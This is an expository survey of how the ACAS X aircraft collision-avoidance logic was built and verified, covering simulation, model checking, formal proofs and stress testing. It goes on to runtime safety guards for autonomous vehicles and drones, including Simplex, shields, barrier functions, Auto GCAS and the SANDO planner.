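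Its predecessor, TCAS, is compulsory on large airliners worldwide. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over several decades, and in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) found among them "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". TCAS also relied on pilots responding as expected. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, it instructed one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS did not reverse its instruction to the second crew, and the aircraft collided.

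Kochenderfer and colleagues, working at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), proposed that engineers write models of aircraft, sensors and pilots, and let a computer work out the collision avoidance rules. They foresaw a difficulty with certification because engineers might not be able to read the resulting logic, so confidence in it would have to come from the method that produced it.

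### How dynamic programming fills the table

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) presents an early version of the model, and *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) sets it out in full. A state consists of the height difference between the two aircraft, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, the pilot's response to it, and the time left until the aircraft are at the same horizontal position. The height difference and the two vertical speeds take 21 values each, the advisory and pilot response have 13 combinations, and the time covers 40 seconds, which gives 40 × 21³ × 13, or about 4.8 million states.

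The actions are the advisories, including "clear of conflict", which leaves the pilot free to fly as planned. A first alert is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and a strengthened alert can raise the rate to 2,500. Both aircraft's vertical speeds vary randomly, except when the pilot is following an advisory. After a first alert, the pilot starts to comply with probability 1/6 in each second, so the chance that the pilot has not started after ten seconds is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%. An earlier model assumed that every pilot responded in the same way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced it in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* because advisories optimised for that response can become less safe when real pilots behave differently.

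A near collision has a large cost. Most of the work on ACAS X defines it as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Alerts, reversals of direction and strengthened advisories have small costs. The Bellman equation, written to minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, then gives the expected total cost of each advisory in each state, and the table stores these totals. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

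The designers therefore penalise near collisions but set no limit on their probability. They accept some risk in return for fewer alerts, because pilots may stop trusting the alerts if too many are unnecessary. In guidance for operators, the FAA states that ACAS "alone does not ensure safe separation in every case".

Some of the optimiser's advice surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When both aircraft are level at nearly the same height, the best action can be to wait a few seconds, because random drift will probably separate them a little and make it clearer whether to climb or descend. An immediate alert might send the pilot the wrong way and have to be reversed.

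In flight the system has to estimate the state from inexact measurements. For example, it estimates the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitude reports rounded to 25 feet. Once a second it computes a probability for each possible state, averages each advisory's costs in the table using those probabilities as weights, and gives the advisory with the lowest average.

Suppose the other aircraft will pass above with probability 0.6 and below with probability 0.4, and the table contains these invented costs:

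| Advisory | Cost if it passes above | Cost if it passes below | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 90 | 10 | 58 |
| Descend | 10 | 90 | 42 |
| No alert | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The system gives no alert, although in either state some other advisory would be better. The averaging is a shortcut, because the table's costs are calculated as if the state will be known exactly from the next second onwards. A full POMDP solution would allow for continuing uncertainty. *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, by Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, used POMDPs for drones with imprecise sensors. The shortcut probably loses little here, since the advisories do not improve the measurements much.

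### Simulated encounters

Near collisions are too rare to count in real traffic, so starting in 2008 Lincoln Laboratory built statistical models from radar recordings and used them to generate millions of realistic encounters. The 2012 tests also replayed over 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, and they included deliberately difficult cases and special procedures such as approaches to parallel runways.

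In these tests ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. Near collisions were 4.8% as frequent with ACAS X as with no system, and 9.0% as frequent with TCAS. But ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues had left such approaches out of the model used for optimisation because they are rarely dangerous without human error. The optimiser therefore treated two aircraft flying close together towards neighbouring runways as a threat.

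The team ran six rounds of tests and adjusted the logic after each. Because it used the same encounter sets for tuning and assessment, the scores may slightly overstate ACAS X's performance.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce later figures that the FAA presented when ACAS X was close to approval:

| Set of encounters | Number | Near collisions with TCAS | Near collisions with ACAS X | Reduction |
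|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, modelled on US radar data | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |

ACAS X is safer on every set of test encounters, but how much safer depends heavily on which encounters the testers choose. It also depends on how they model pilots and sensors. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues argue that existing validation methods account for the uncertainty in both only to a limited extent.

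### Model checking the table

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking to look for rare events that simulation might miss. They could not get the current version of ACAS X, so they rebuilt the table from the 2011 publication. PRISM could load a simplified model but not analyse it in the time they allowed, so they wrote their own checker. Costs at t seconds depend only on those at t − 1, so the checker could keep the costs for one second in memory instead of those for 40.

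They first computed the probability of a near collision, which was 6.9 in 10,000 from the worst starting state. Given that the pilot always complies at once, it fell to 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. In this model, nearly all the risk comes from slow or absent responses. The result is not a good guide to real flights unless the pilot's assumed 1/6 chance of responding each second is roughly right.

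The checker also produced the most likely sequence of events that leads to a near collision even though the pilot obeys the system. The equipped aircraft starts 1,000 feet below the other and climbs fast enough to pass well above it. With 22 seconds left, the other aircraft also begins to climb, which narrows the gap. Seven seconds later, ACAS X instructs the pilot of the equipped aircraft to descend. At that moment the other aircraft's climb starts to slow, so the two end up 100 feet apart.

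Another query concerned a gap, visible in plots of the table, where the system gives no alert although a near collision is imminent. The probability of reaching this situation was at most 0.3% from any starting state. A third query showed that the system sometimes issues an alert, cancels it and issues a new one. The model penalises reversals and gives a small reward for ending an alert, so von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspect that cancelling an alert and starting again may have scored better in the optimisation than reversing it.

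Their most useful finding was that a table computed on a finer grid, with the same costs, had significantly more near collisions and fewer alerts. They had expected it to be safer. The finer table did achieve a lower total cost, as it should, because the reduction in alerts outweighed the added near collisions. A team that keeps its penalties fixed while improving its model can therefore end up with a riskier policy. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou recommend setting targets for each measure and then searching the trade-off curve for costs that meet them. On finer grids, this search found policies with 15% to 17% fewer near collisions and no more alerts than the original.

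The checker's result also depends on the grid. For the original table, the average probability of a near collision was 4.9 in 10,000 on a grid twice as fine as the table's own, and 2.9 in 10,000 on a much finer one. A simulation of 38.8 million runs without a grid gave about 2.5 in 10,000. Here the coarse grids overstated the risk, which is safer than understating it, but they are not guaranteed to do so in general.

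*Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) computed the probabilities of chosen events and the most likely paths to them.

### Proving where an advisory is safe

Simulation and model checking use the same kind of model that produced the table, so they can share its mistakes. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) started instead from the equations of motion. They modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous movement with discrete decisions, without using probabilities or a grid.

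They make the strict assumptions that both aircraft fly straight as seen from above, the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, and the sensors are perfect. They also assume that the pilot complies within a set delay and accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at a quarter of gravity or more.

Suppose the advisory is to climb at a speed of at least u, the aircraft's present vertical speed is v, the acceleration is a, and the pilot responds at once. The lowest path that complies gains height

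h(t) = v·t + a·t²/2 until the climb reaches u, and h(t) = u·t − (u − v)²/(2a) after that

The other aircraft is safe if, at every moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path. A pilot who climbs faster than required only increases the separation.

A level aircraft told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, accelerates for about three seconds and needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If another level aircraft approaches head-on at the same height, with a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe only if it comes when they are more than about 4,950 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, that distance rises to about 8,950 feet. The proof for delayed responses is more demanding because it also covers a pilot who moves the wrong way during the delay.

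*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem in a compact form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L is the condition that the advisory is safe in the current position. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test ?L or keeps the old one (skip), the pilot chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that no near collision ever follows if the aircraft start in a safe position. The work took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive the formula for the safe region automatically.

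### Where the table and the theorem disagreed

The theorem applies to any system that issues only advisories satisfying L, but ACAS X was not designed to do that. Jeannin and colleagues therefore compared the safe regions with version 13 of the table at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of its grid values. Each comparison needed only some arithmetic because the theorem already covered every possible future.

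With a three-second delay, at 97.7% of the points either the table's advisory was safe or no advisory could be proved safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table chose an advisory outside its safe region although a provably safe one existed. Many of the points describe situations that hardly ever occur, so these percentages are not probabilities. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, later limited this comparison to the roughly 196 billion points with no previous alert and again found about 15 billion disagreements, nearly 8% of the smaller total.

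In one disagreement, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they pass in about 22 seconds. Without advice, the climbing aircraft would pass about 1,000 feet above the other. The table's advice is not to climb. The equipped aircraft gains another 155 feet as it levels off, the other descends 1,111 feet, and they pass 66 feet apart vertically.

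The main cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, and the designers began improving that part of the system. They had independently found a very similar case through simulation. The proof's advantage over simulation was that it showed how widespread such cases were across the whole table.

Many of the other disagreements were deliberate. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary, whereas the 2015 analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever. The 2016 paper therefore also accepts an advisory as "safeable" if a later one can still prevent a near collision. This reduced the disagreements to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and accelerations.

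One remaining case involves two descending aircraft, 1,500 feet apart, with the equipped one 300 feet below the other. The table's advisory to the lower pilot is to maintain a descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft is descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the strongest advisory available later is to descend at 2,500, so the lower aircraft cannot descend fast enough to stay below it. An initial advisory to stop descending or to climb would have avoided the conflict. Jeannin and colleagues turned such cases into test encounters and gave them to the designers. They also proposed building the safe regions into ACAS X, either as a cost during optimisation or as a check on each advisory in flight.

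Even a table with no disagreements would not have been fully verified, because ACAS X interpolates between grid points by averaging the values at the surrounding points. As in the example with noisy sensors, an average can favour an advisory that is best at none of those points. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. The theorem applies at every point and does not depend on the version of the table, so it can be reused for later versions.

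In real encounters, a second pilot may also turn, climb or descend. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the proofs to games in which the two pilots' actions may interfere with each other.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

Lee and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for failures without trying to prove their absence. Their method, adaptive stress testing, runs the real ACAS X software in a simulator and treats the random events around it as the actions of a second planner, whose goal is to cause a near collision. For a whole encounter this planner's reward is

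Σ log p(xₜ) + (a bonus for a near collision, or minus the closest distance if there is none)

where p(xₜ) is the probability density of the random events in second t. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a high total means a probable sequence of events. Without that term, the planner would mostly find failures in which someone flies absurdly.

The planner controls only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so it doesn't need access to ACAS X's internals. It uses a tree search to try many sequences of seeds, concentrating on the promising ones. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. With the same computing time, ordinary random simulation found none in two-aircraft encounters. Because the search steers every encounter towards a near collision, these figures are not failure rates for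 ACAS X.

Most of the failures combined several unlucky events. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the alert but before the pilots responded, so the pilot advised to climb was by then below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two and none made room. The designers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

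Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to find encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 sequences in which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not, and 39 with the opposite result. In some of the 28, ACAS X had alerted later than TCAS. Alerting later is one reason ACAS X disturbs pilots less often, but it also contributes to failures like these.

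The simulator assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who comply perfectly after five seconds, or three for later advisories, so the search could not find failures that depend on bad measurements or noncompliant pilots. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, later applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's route. It found more failures than the baseline methods did, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

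### Neural networks for drones

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, can advise turns. Its table was too big to store easily on board, so researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together approximate it in a thousandth of the space. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at the same height. The networks each have six layers of 50 neurons.

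A network can give bad advice between the points used to train it, and testing individual inputs cannot rule that out. Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, can prove statements about every input in a given range. Each neuron outputs the larger of zero and its input. Fixing which of the two applies to each neuron makes the network linear and easy to analyse, but 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex postpones these choices and makes only those the proof requires.

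Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex solver to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. For example, they proved that the network will advise a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

An aircraft can still collide when this property holds, because the property concerns one answer from one network, while a collision depends on a long series of answers and on how the aircraft moves between them. A system that alternated between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn each second would satisfy the property every time but keep the aircraft on roughly the same course. A turn can also come too late or go the wrong way. A proof of safety has to cover the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's position and the new position becomes the network's next input.

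Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the drone turns exactly as advised, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt.
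2. For each cell, compute exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier.
3. Round those states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep the states for which the advice matches the move.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the path reaches a state in which the aircraft are too far apart for the system to be active.

If no path gets back that far, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one does, the final step is to replay it without rounding.

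The method usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the replay too. In one case, a slow drone turned as soon as a fast aircraft came within range, and they still collided. In another, the drone was already moving clear of an aircraft approaching from behind, and the networks turned it back into that aircraft's path. Comparing average collision rates can hide a case like the second, because a system that prevents many collisions may still cause a few.

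Bak and Tran then restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe for that range in about 32 minutes. The original system failed again at 964 feet per second. The proof does not cover the original networks even within the restricted speed range, because rounding changes their inputs. It would apply to a drone that rounded its inputs the same way in flight, but only under the same ideal assumptions.

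Random simulation would have had trouble finding these failures. In encounters where the height difference was changing, 150 million simulations produced about seven near collisions, none with the drone flying faster than 343 feet per second.

### Standards and service in 2026

Bak and Tran tested an early prototype, so their result does not show that the standardised ACAS Xu is unsafe. The other checks also tested development versions, and a new table can behave differently from the previous one.

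RTCA, the US standards body for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. The standard covers Xa, for airliners, and Xo, which adds modes for special operations such as closely spaced approaches. EUROCAE (2023) lists the European equivalent as ED-256. RTCA published a standard for Xu in 2020 and one for sXu, for small drones, in 2022. Unmanned Airspace reports that new FAA standards for drones, which took effect on 26 February 2026, include a class of radar designed to support Xu.

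Adoption on airliners has been slow. The FAA's approval standard for Xa and Xo has been in force since 28 February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II in March 2022. But an undated FAA presentation, from March 2022 or later, shows that the agency had granted no certifications for the new system.

A collision between an airliner and a helicopter near Washington in January 2025 revived interest in ACAS X. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes an MIT simulation of the accident in which only ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, consistently avoided the collision. On 15 April 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act. According to AVI-GO's *ALERT Act Passes House; Business Jet Operators Temporarily Exempt from Mandatory Retrofit* (2026), the bill would require ACAS X on aircraft with 30 or more seats that must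 already carry TCAS, but its prospects in the Senate were uncertain. TCAS was evidently still the usual equipment on airliners that spring, since a mandate would hardly be needed if most of them already had ACAS X.

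## Guarding the planner while the vehicle moves, 2001–2026

Jeannin and colleagues suggested checking each ACAS X advisory against the proven safe region during flight. To rule out collisions, a team would then have to verify the check and the theorem behind it, but not the table of advisories. Engineers call such a check a runtime guard, a small, separately verified component that blocks or replaces a planner's unsafe actions during operation, usually by handing over to a fallback controller, such as one that brakes to a stop. Designers can then make the planner as complicated as they like and change it without repeating the safety proof.

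### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois published the best-known version of this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers can trust. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

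Sha illustrates the principle with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a team has verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a faster one. The team can allow the fast program only to reorder the items, then check in a single pass that they are in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts them instead, so the output is always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

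There is often no quick way to tell whether a command to a vehicle is correct, but it is enough to know that the vehicle will still be recoverable afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others without proof that they are correct. He cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software was new and complex, and whose backup used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the backup can handle.

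A guarded planner still requires some verification. According to Sha, the simple controller must work despite every fault the team has assumed, it must run on time, and faulty complex software must not be able to corrupt it. The guard also needs information that doesn't come from the planner's model. On Earth Observing-1, a program generated some of the executive's checks from that model, so an error in the model could get past both the planner and those checks.

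### When to accept the planner's action

The guard's rule uses two kinds of set. The reachable set Reach(x, a) contains every state the vehicle may pass through before the next check if it starts in state x and takes action a, allowing for all the disturbances in the model. A set K of safe states is invariant under the fallback controller if the fallback, starting anywhere in K, keeps the vehicle in K for ever. The guard accepts the planner's action only if

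Reach(x, a) ⊆ K

and otherwise runs the fallback. A vehicle that starts in K then never leaves it, because accepted actions keep it there by the test and the fallback keeps it there by invariance. This argument holds however the planner chose its action.

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall, and its fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. From speed v, the distance it needs to stop is

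D(v) = 0.2v + v² / (2 × 5)

which at 10 m/s is 2 + 10 = 12 metres. K contains the states in which the wall is at least D(v) away. (Once braking has begun, the term for the delay drops out, so the state must also record whether the brakes are on.)

If the guard checks every half second and the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres from the wall, the guard lets the planner accelerate at 2 m/s². Half a second later the vehicle will be doing 11 m/s with 14.75 metres left, and it will need 14.3 metres to stop. From 19 metres away, the guard rejects the same action because it would leave only 13.75 metres. It would still accept a steady 10 m/s, which would leave 14 metres when the vehicle needs 12 to stop.

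On a slippery surface that allows braking at only 3 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 18.7 metres. A guard designed for 5 m/s² lets the vehicle get within 12 metres of the wall before braking, so the vehicle hits it at about 6.3 m/s. The proof is valid, but its assumption about braking is false. A team can design the guard for 3 m/s² everywhere, but if the sensors see only 12 metres ahead, the highest speed it allows falls from 10 to 7.9 m/s, even on dry ground.

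No formula as simple as D(v) covers a car that steers and brakes at once. Schürmann, Heß and colleagues point out in *Ensuring Drivability of Planned Motions Using Formal Methods* that nobody can compute exact reachable sets for arbitrary nonlinear systems, so they compute larger sets that are certain to contain the exact ones. This overestimate is safe, but it makes the guard reject some harmless actions. To save computation while driving, they compute these sets in advance for a library of short manoeuvres. One manoeuvre may follow another if the later one can start from every state in which the earlier one can end.

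Schürmann and colleagues also address the problem of false assumptions by comparing their vehicle model with recordings of test drives. They choose the model's disturbances so that it includes everything the real vehicle did in those recordings. This validates the model only for the conditions recorded. Test drives on dry roads, for example, would not show how the car brakes on ice.

### Shields computed from a specification

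When the rules concern discrete events, a computer can find K by searching a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, does this for rules in temporal logic and calls the resulting guard a shield. The software it guards learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a method called reinforcement learning.

The search treats the surroundings as an opponent. It starts with all the states that obey the rule and discards those in which every available action might break the rule. It then repeatedly discards states in which every action might lead to a discarded state, until there are no more to discard. The remaining states form the largest possible K, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in K.

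A hypothetical rover must return to its charger before its battery runs out. Each step uses one unit of energy on firm ground and two on sand, and the terrain ahead is unknown. Waiting uses one unit. The search first discards the state in which the rover is one step from the charger with no energy left, because the rover is stranded. It then discards the state with one unit left at the same distance, because moving might take two units and waiting leads to the state already discarded. Eventually, the search keeps only states with at least two units for every step back to the charger.

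With a ten-unit battery, the shield always lets the rover go two steps out. It allows a third only if the first two were on firm ground. If all the ground is firm, an unguarded rover could go five steps out and return safely, two steps farther than the shield allows.

Alshiekh and colleagues report that their shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and that shielding usually improved learning, probably because an agent that is still learning no longer wastes trials on disasters. A planner that already chooses the best actions in its own model can't gain in this way, and blocking some of those actions will either lower its expected reward in that model or leave it unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of shielding is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

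*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) applies the same division of labour to cars. The model checker UPPAAL first collects every combination of state and action that avoids collisions and stays on the road. Many of these are inefficient, such as waiting almost until the time limit before turning left at a junction. Reinforcement learning then searches this safe set for the choices with the highest reward.

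In earlier experiments that Gu cites, however, the computing time for the exhaustive search rose exponentially with the length of the drive. The original version of the tool also allowed only two turning speeds. A shield performs a simple task during the drive, but computing it can lead to the same state explosion as verifying the planner.

Wind, wheel slip or sensor noise can make every action slightly risky, which leaves K empty. A probabilistic shield computes the lowest probability of breaking the rule after each action, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) moves this calculation to runtime, so the shield does not have to cover every state in advance.

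Limiting the risk of each decision does not cap the risk of the whole mission, because small risks add up. A mission-wide cap is difficult to enforce by blocking individual actions. In Junges and colleagues' example with a cap of 0.3, two choices were each acceptable alone but not together. The shield has to forbid one of them, and the better one to forbid depends on the rewards. Junges and colleagues also prove that the number of such minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states.

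The program computes a set of permitted actions such that any policy using only those actions stays within the cap. The vehicle then learns the lowest-cost policy within that set. The program excludes this policy, computes another permitted set and repeats until the cost is low enough or no better policy can exist.

A shield is also built for a particular specification. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) extends the method to specifications with parameters that may change during operation.

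### Barrier functions

The guard in the braking example does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It is a function h of the vehicle's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At each moment the guard chooses the control closest to the planner's request that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

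For the vehicle and the wall, if the delay is ignored, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop, d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall and b the braking rate. The condition then limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ b · (α · h / v − 1)

At 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the guard has these effects:

| Distance to spare | What the guard allows |
|---|---|
| 30 m | Acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s² |
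| 20 m | Steady speed at most |
| 10 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 0 m | Full braking at 5 m/s² |

A larger α lets the planner keep its speed for longer and makes the eventual braking sharper. The guarantee depends on the same braking rate as before and also requires that some available control always satisfies the condition. Full braking does so here, but finding a suitable h for a complicated vehicle can be hard. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a planner for drones, says that barrier functions give rigorous guarantees but can take a lot of computation in cluttered three-dimensional spaces.

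### A guard in fighter jets

Since late 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a guard that can take control from the pilot. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness or orientation. DefenceTalk quotes a count of 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

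The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path from its navigation data and known performance, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. The system does not depend on why the aircraft is heading for the ground, so it would work the same way if a faulty planner were flying.

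Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One pilot was a student who passed out in a high-speed manoeuvre and regained consciousness as the aircraft recovered. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that the head of Lockheed's Israeli branch had called these figures minimums, and that Israel's F-16s would soon get the system. Aviation Week (2026) reported that the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

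These rescues were real, not simulated, so they are unusually good evidence that a guard can work. They do not give a success rate, because a count of rescues leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but the rescues alone cannot confirm this.

Air Combat Command lists activating only when necessary as one of the system's requirements. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that intervened too early would spoil the mission or tempt them to switch it off. Waiting until the last instant disrupts the mission less, but it leaves little margin for error in the satellite positioning and terrain data that AFRL notes the system relies on.

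### Guards for cars in traffic

Unlike the mapped ground, other road users move, so a guard for a car has to compute reachable sets for them as well and check that the car's own set never overlaps with theirs. Schürmann and colleagues prove safety up to a fixed time ahead. To extend the proof indefinitely, they refer to fail-safe manoeuvres, which bring the car to a safe state if the next plan fails the check.

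In 2020 Christian Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich applied this approach to critical situations recorded in city traffic. Their guard accounted for every movement that traffic rules allow other road users to make, and kept a verified fallback manoeuvre ready. The car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even when its planner ignored all other road users. This result supports the claim that the planner itself need not be verified. However, the guarantee covers only accidents that the car would cause, not those caused by, for example, a driver who runs a red light. The test was also limited because recorded traffic cannot react to the car.

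### SANDO's corridors through moving obstacles

SANDO, which Kota Kondo and colleagues developed at MIT, puts the reachable sets inside the planner. It steers a drone without a map through places where obstacles move unpredictably. The planner assumes only a maximum speed for each obstacle. It divides the next stretch of flight into pieces of equal duration, usually five, and computes the region each obstacle could have reached by the end of each piece. It then looks for a smooth path that stays out of all these regions.

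If an obstacle moves at up to 1 m/s and each piece lasts 0.4 seconds, the safety margin is 0.4 metres for the first piece and 2 metres for the fifth. The planner adds the drone's own size and an allowance ε for errors in the obstacle's estimated position. Each curve in the path lies within the region spanned by four control points, so keeping those points inside an obstacle-free region with flat sides keeps the whole curve inside it. Many other planners check the path only at selected moments.

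Kondo and colleagues prove that the drone cannot collide before the end of its current plan if five assumptions hold:

- No obstacle exceeds its assumed maximum speed.
- The error in each obstacle's position is at most ε.
- No obstacle is larger than its estimated size.
- The drone follows its planned path exactly.
- Every moving obstacle that the drone is not tracking is still in space it has not yet observed.

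They tested the planner in a simulated forest of 100 by 40 metres, where about 65% of the obstacles moved. Each percentage below is the share of ten runs in which the drone reached its goal without a collision. The right-hand column gives the result for the best of several settings.

| Obstacles | True positions, growing margins | True positions, largest margin throughout | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
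| 50 | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 200 | 100% | 30% | 40% |

When the drone received the obstacles' true positions, the simulation met the theorem's assumptions, so the lack of collisions was expected. The drone could also reach its goal, which is more informative. Among 200 obstacles, none of the three rival planners succeeded in more than 80% of runs, although they received more information about the obstacles.

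The middle column shows how excessive caution hurts performance. Using the largest margin for the whole flight is just as safe in theory, but among 200 obstacles it usually left the drone with no way through. Successful runs took 34 seconds on average, compared with 26.3 seconds with growing margins.

Most of the collisions in the camera-only runs happened because the drone detected a moving obstacle too late. The proof did not apply to these collisions because it covers only obstacles that the drone is tracking or that are still in unobserved space. It does not cover an obstacle that starts to move after the drone has mapped it as stationary.

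Kondo and colleagues also flew a real drone 18 times, 12 of them among moving obstacles, without a collision. In the four flights where they could measure the error in the obstacles' estimated positions, it averaged between 0.29 and 0.43 metres, while ε was 0.3. The drone also strayed from its planned path by 0.21 to 0.57 metres on average. Kondo and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the guarantee "does not strictly hold on hardware". *MIT's drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* (Kardoudi, 2026) nevertheless describes the system as guaranteeing collision avoidance.

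Without the guarantee, the flights count as ordinary tests. Twelve flights without a collision, even if independent and typical, would rule out only collision rates above about 22% per flight at 95% confidence. In one flight, the drone began to track an obstacle 1.2 seconds before passing it. For the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of its attempts to find a new plan failed, and it flew on using earlier plans.

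### When there is no safe place to stop

Every SANDO plan ends with the drone at a standstill. If the planner finds no new plan in time, the drone completes the old one and hovers. The proof covers only the duration of the plan, so it does not rule out an obstacle flying into the hovering drone. Hovering is therefore a fallback, but the set of hovering states is not invariant when obstacles can move.

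Kondo and colleagues point out that a drone can stay safe by fleeing from approaching obstacles indefinitely only if it is faster than all of them and has open space around it. Other planners guarantee that a new plan will always exist by working towards a fixed end time, which does not suit a long flight of unknown duration. Computing a lasting safety guarantee within milliseconds, among many moving obstacles, remains an open problem.

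Other vehicles have similar difficulties. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, a car that stops on a railway crossing is in danger, and IceNode cannot surface through an ice shelf. An intervention can itself create a hazard, as when the safety system of the self-driving car described earlier braked in the middle of a junction. Such vehicles need a longer manoeuvre as their fallback, such as a diversion to an airport. As that manoeuvre gets longer, verifying it becomes more like verifying a second planner.

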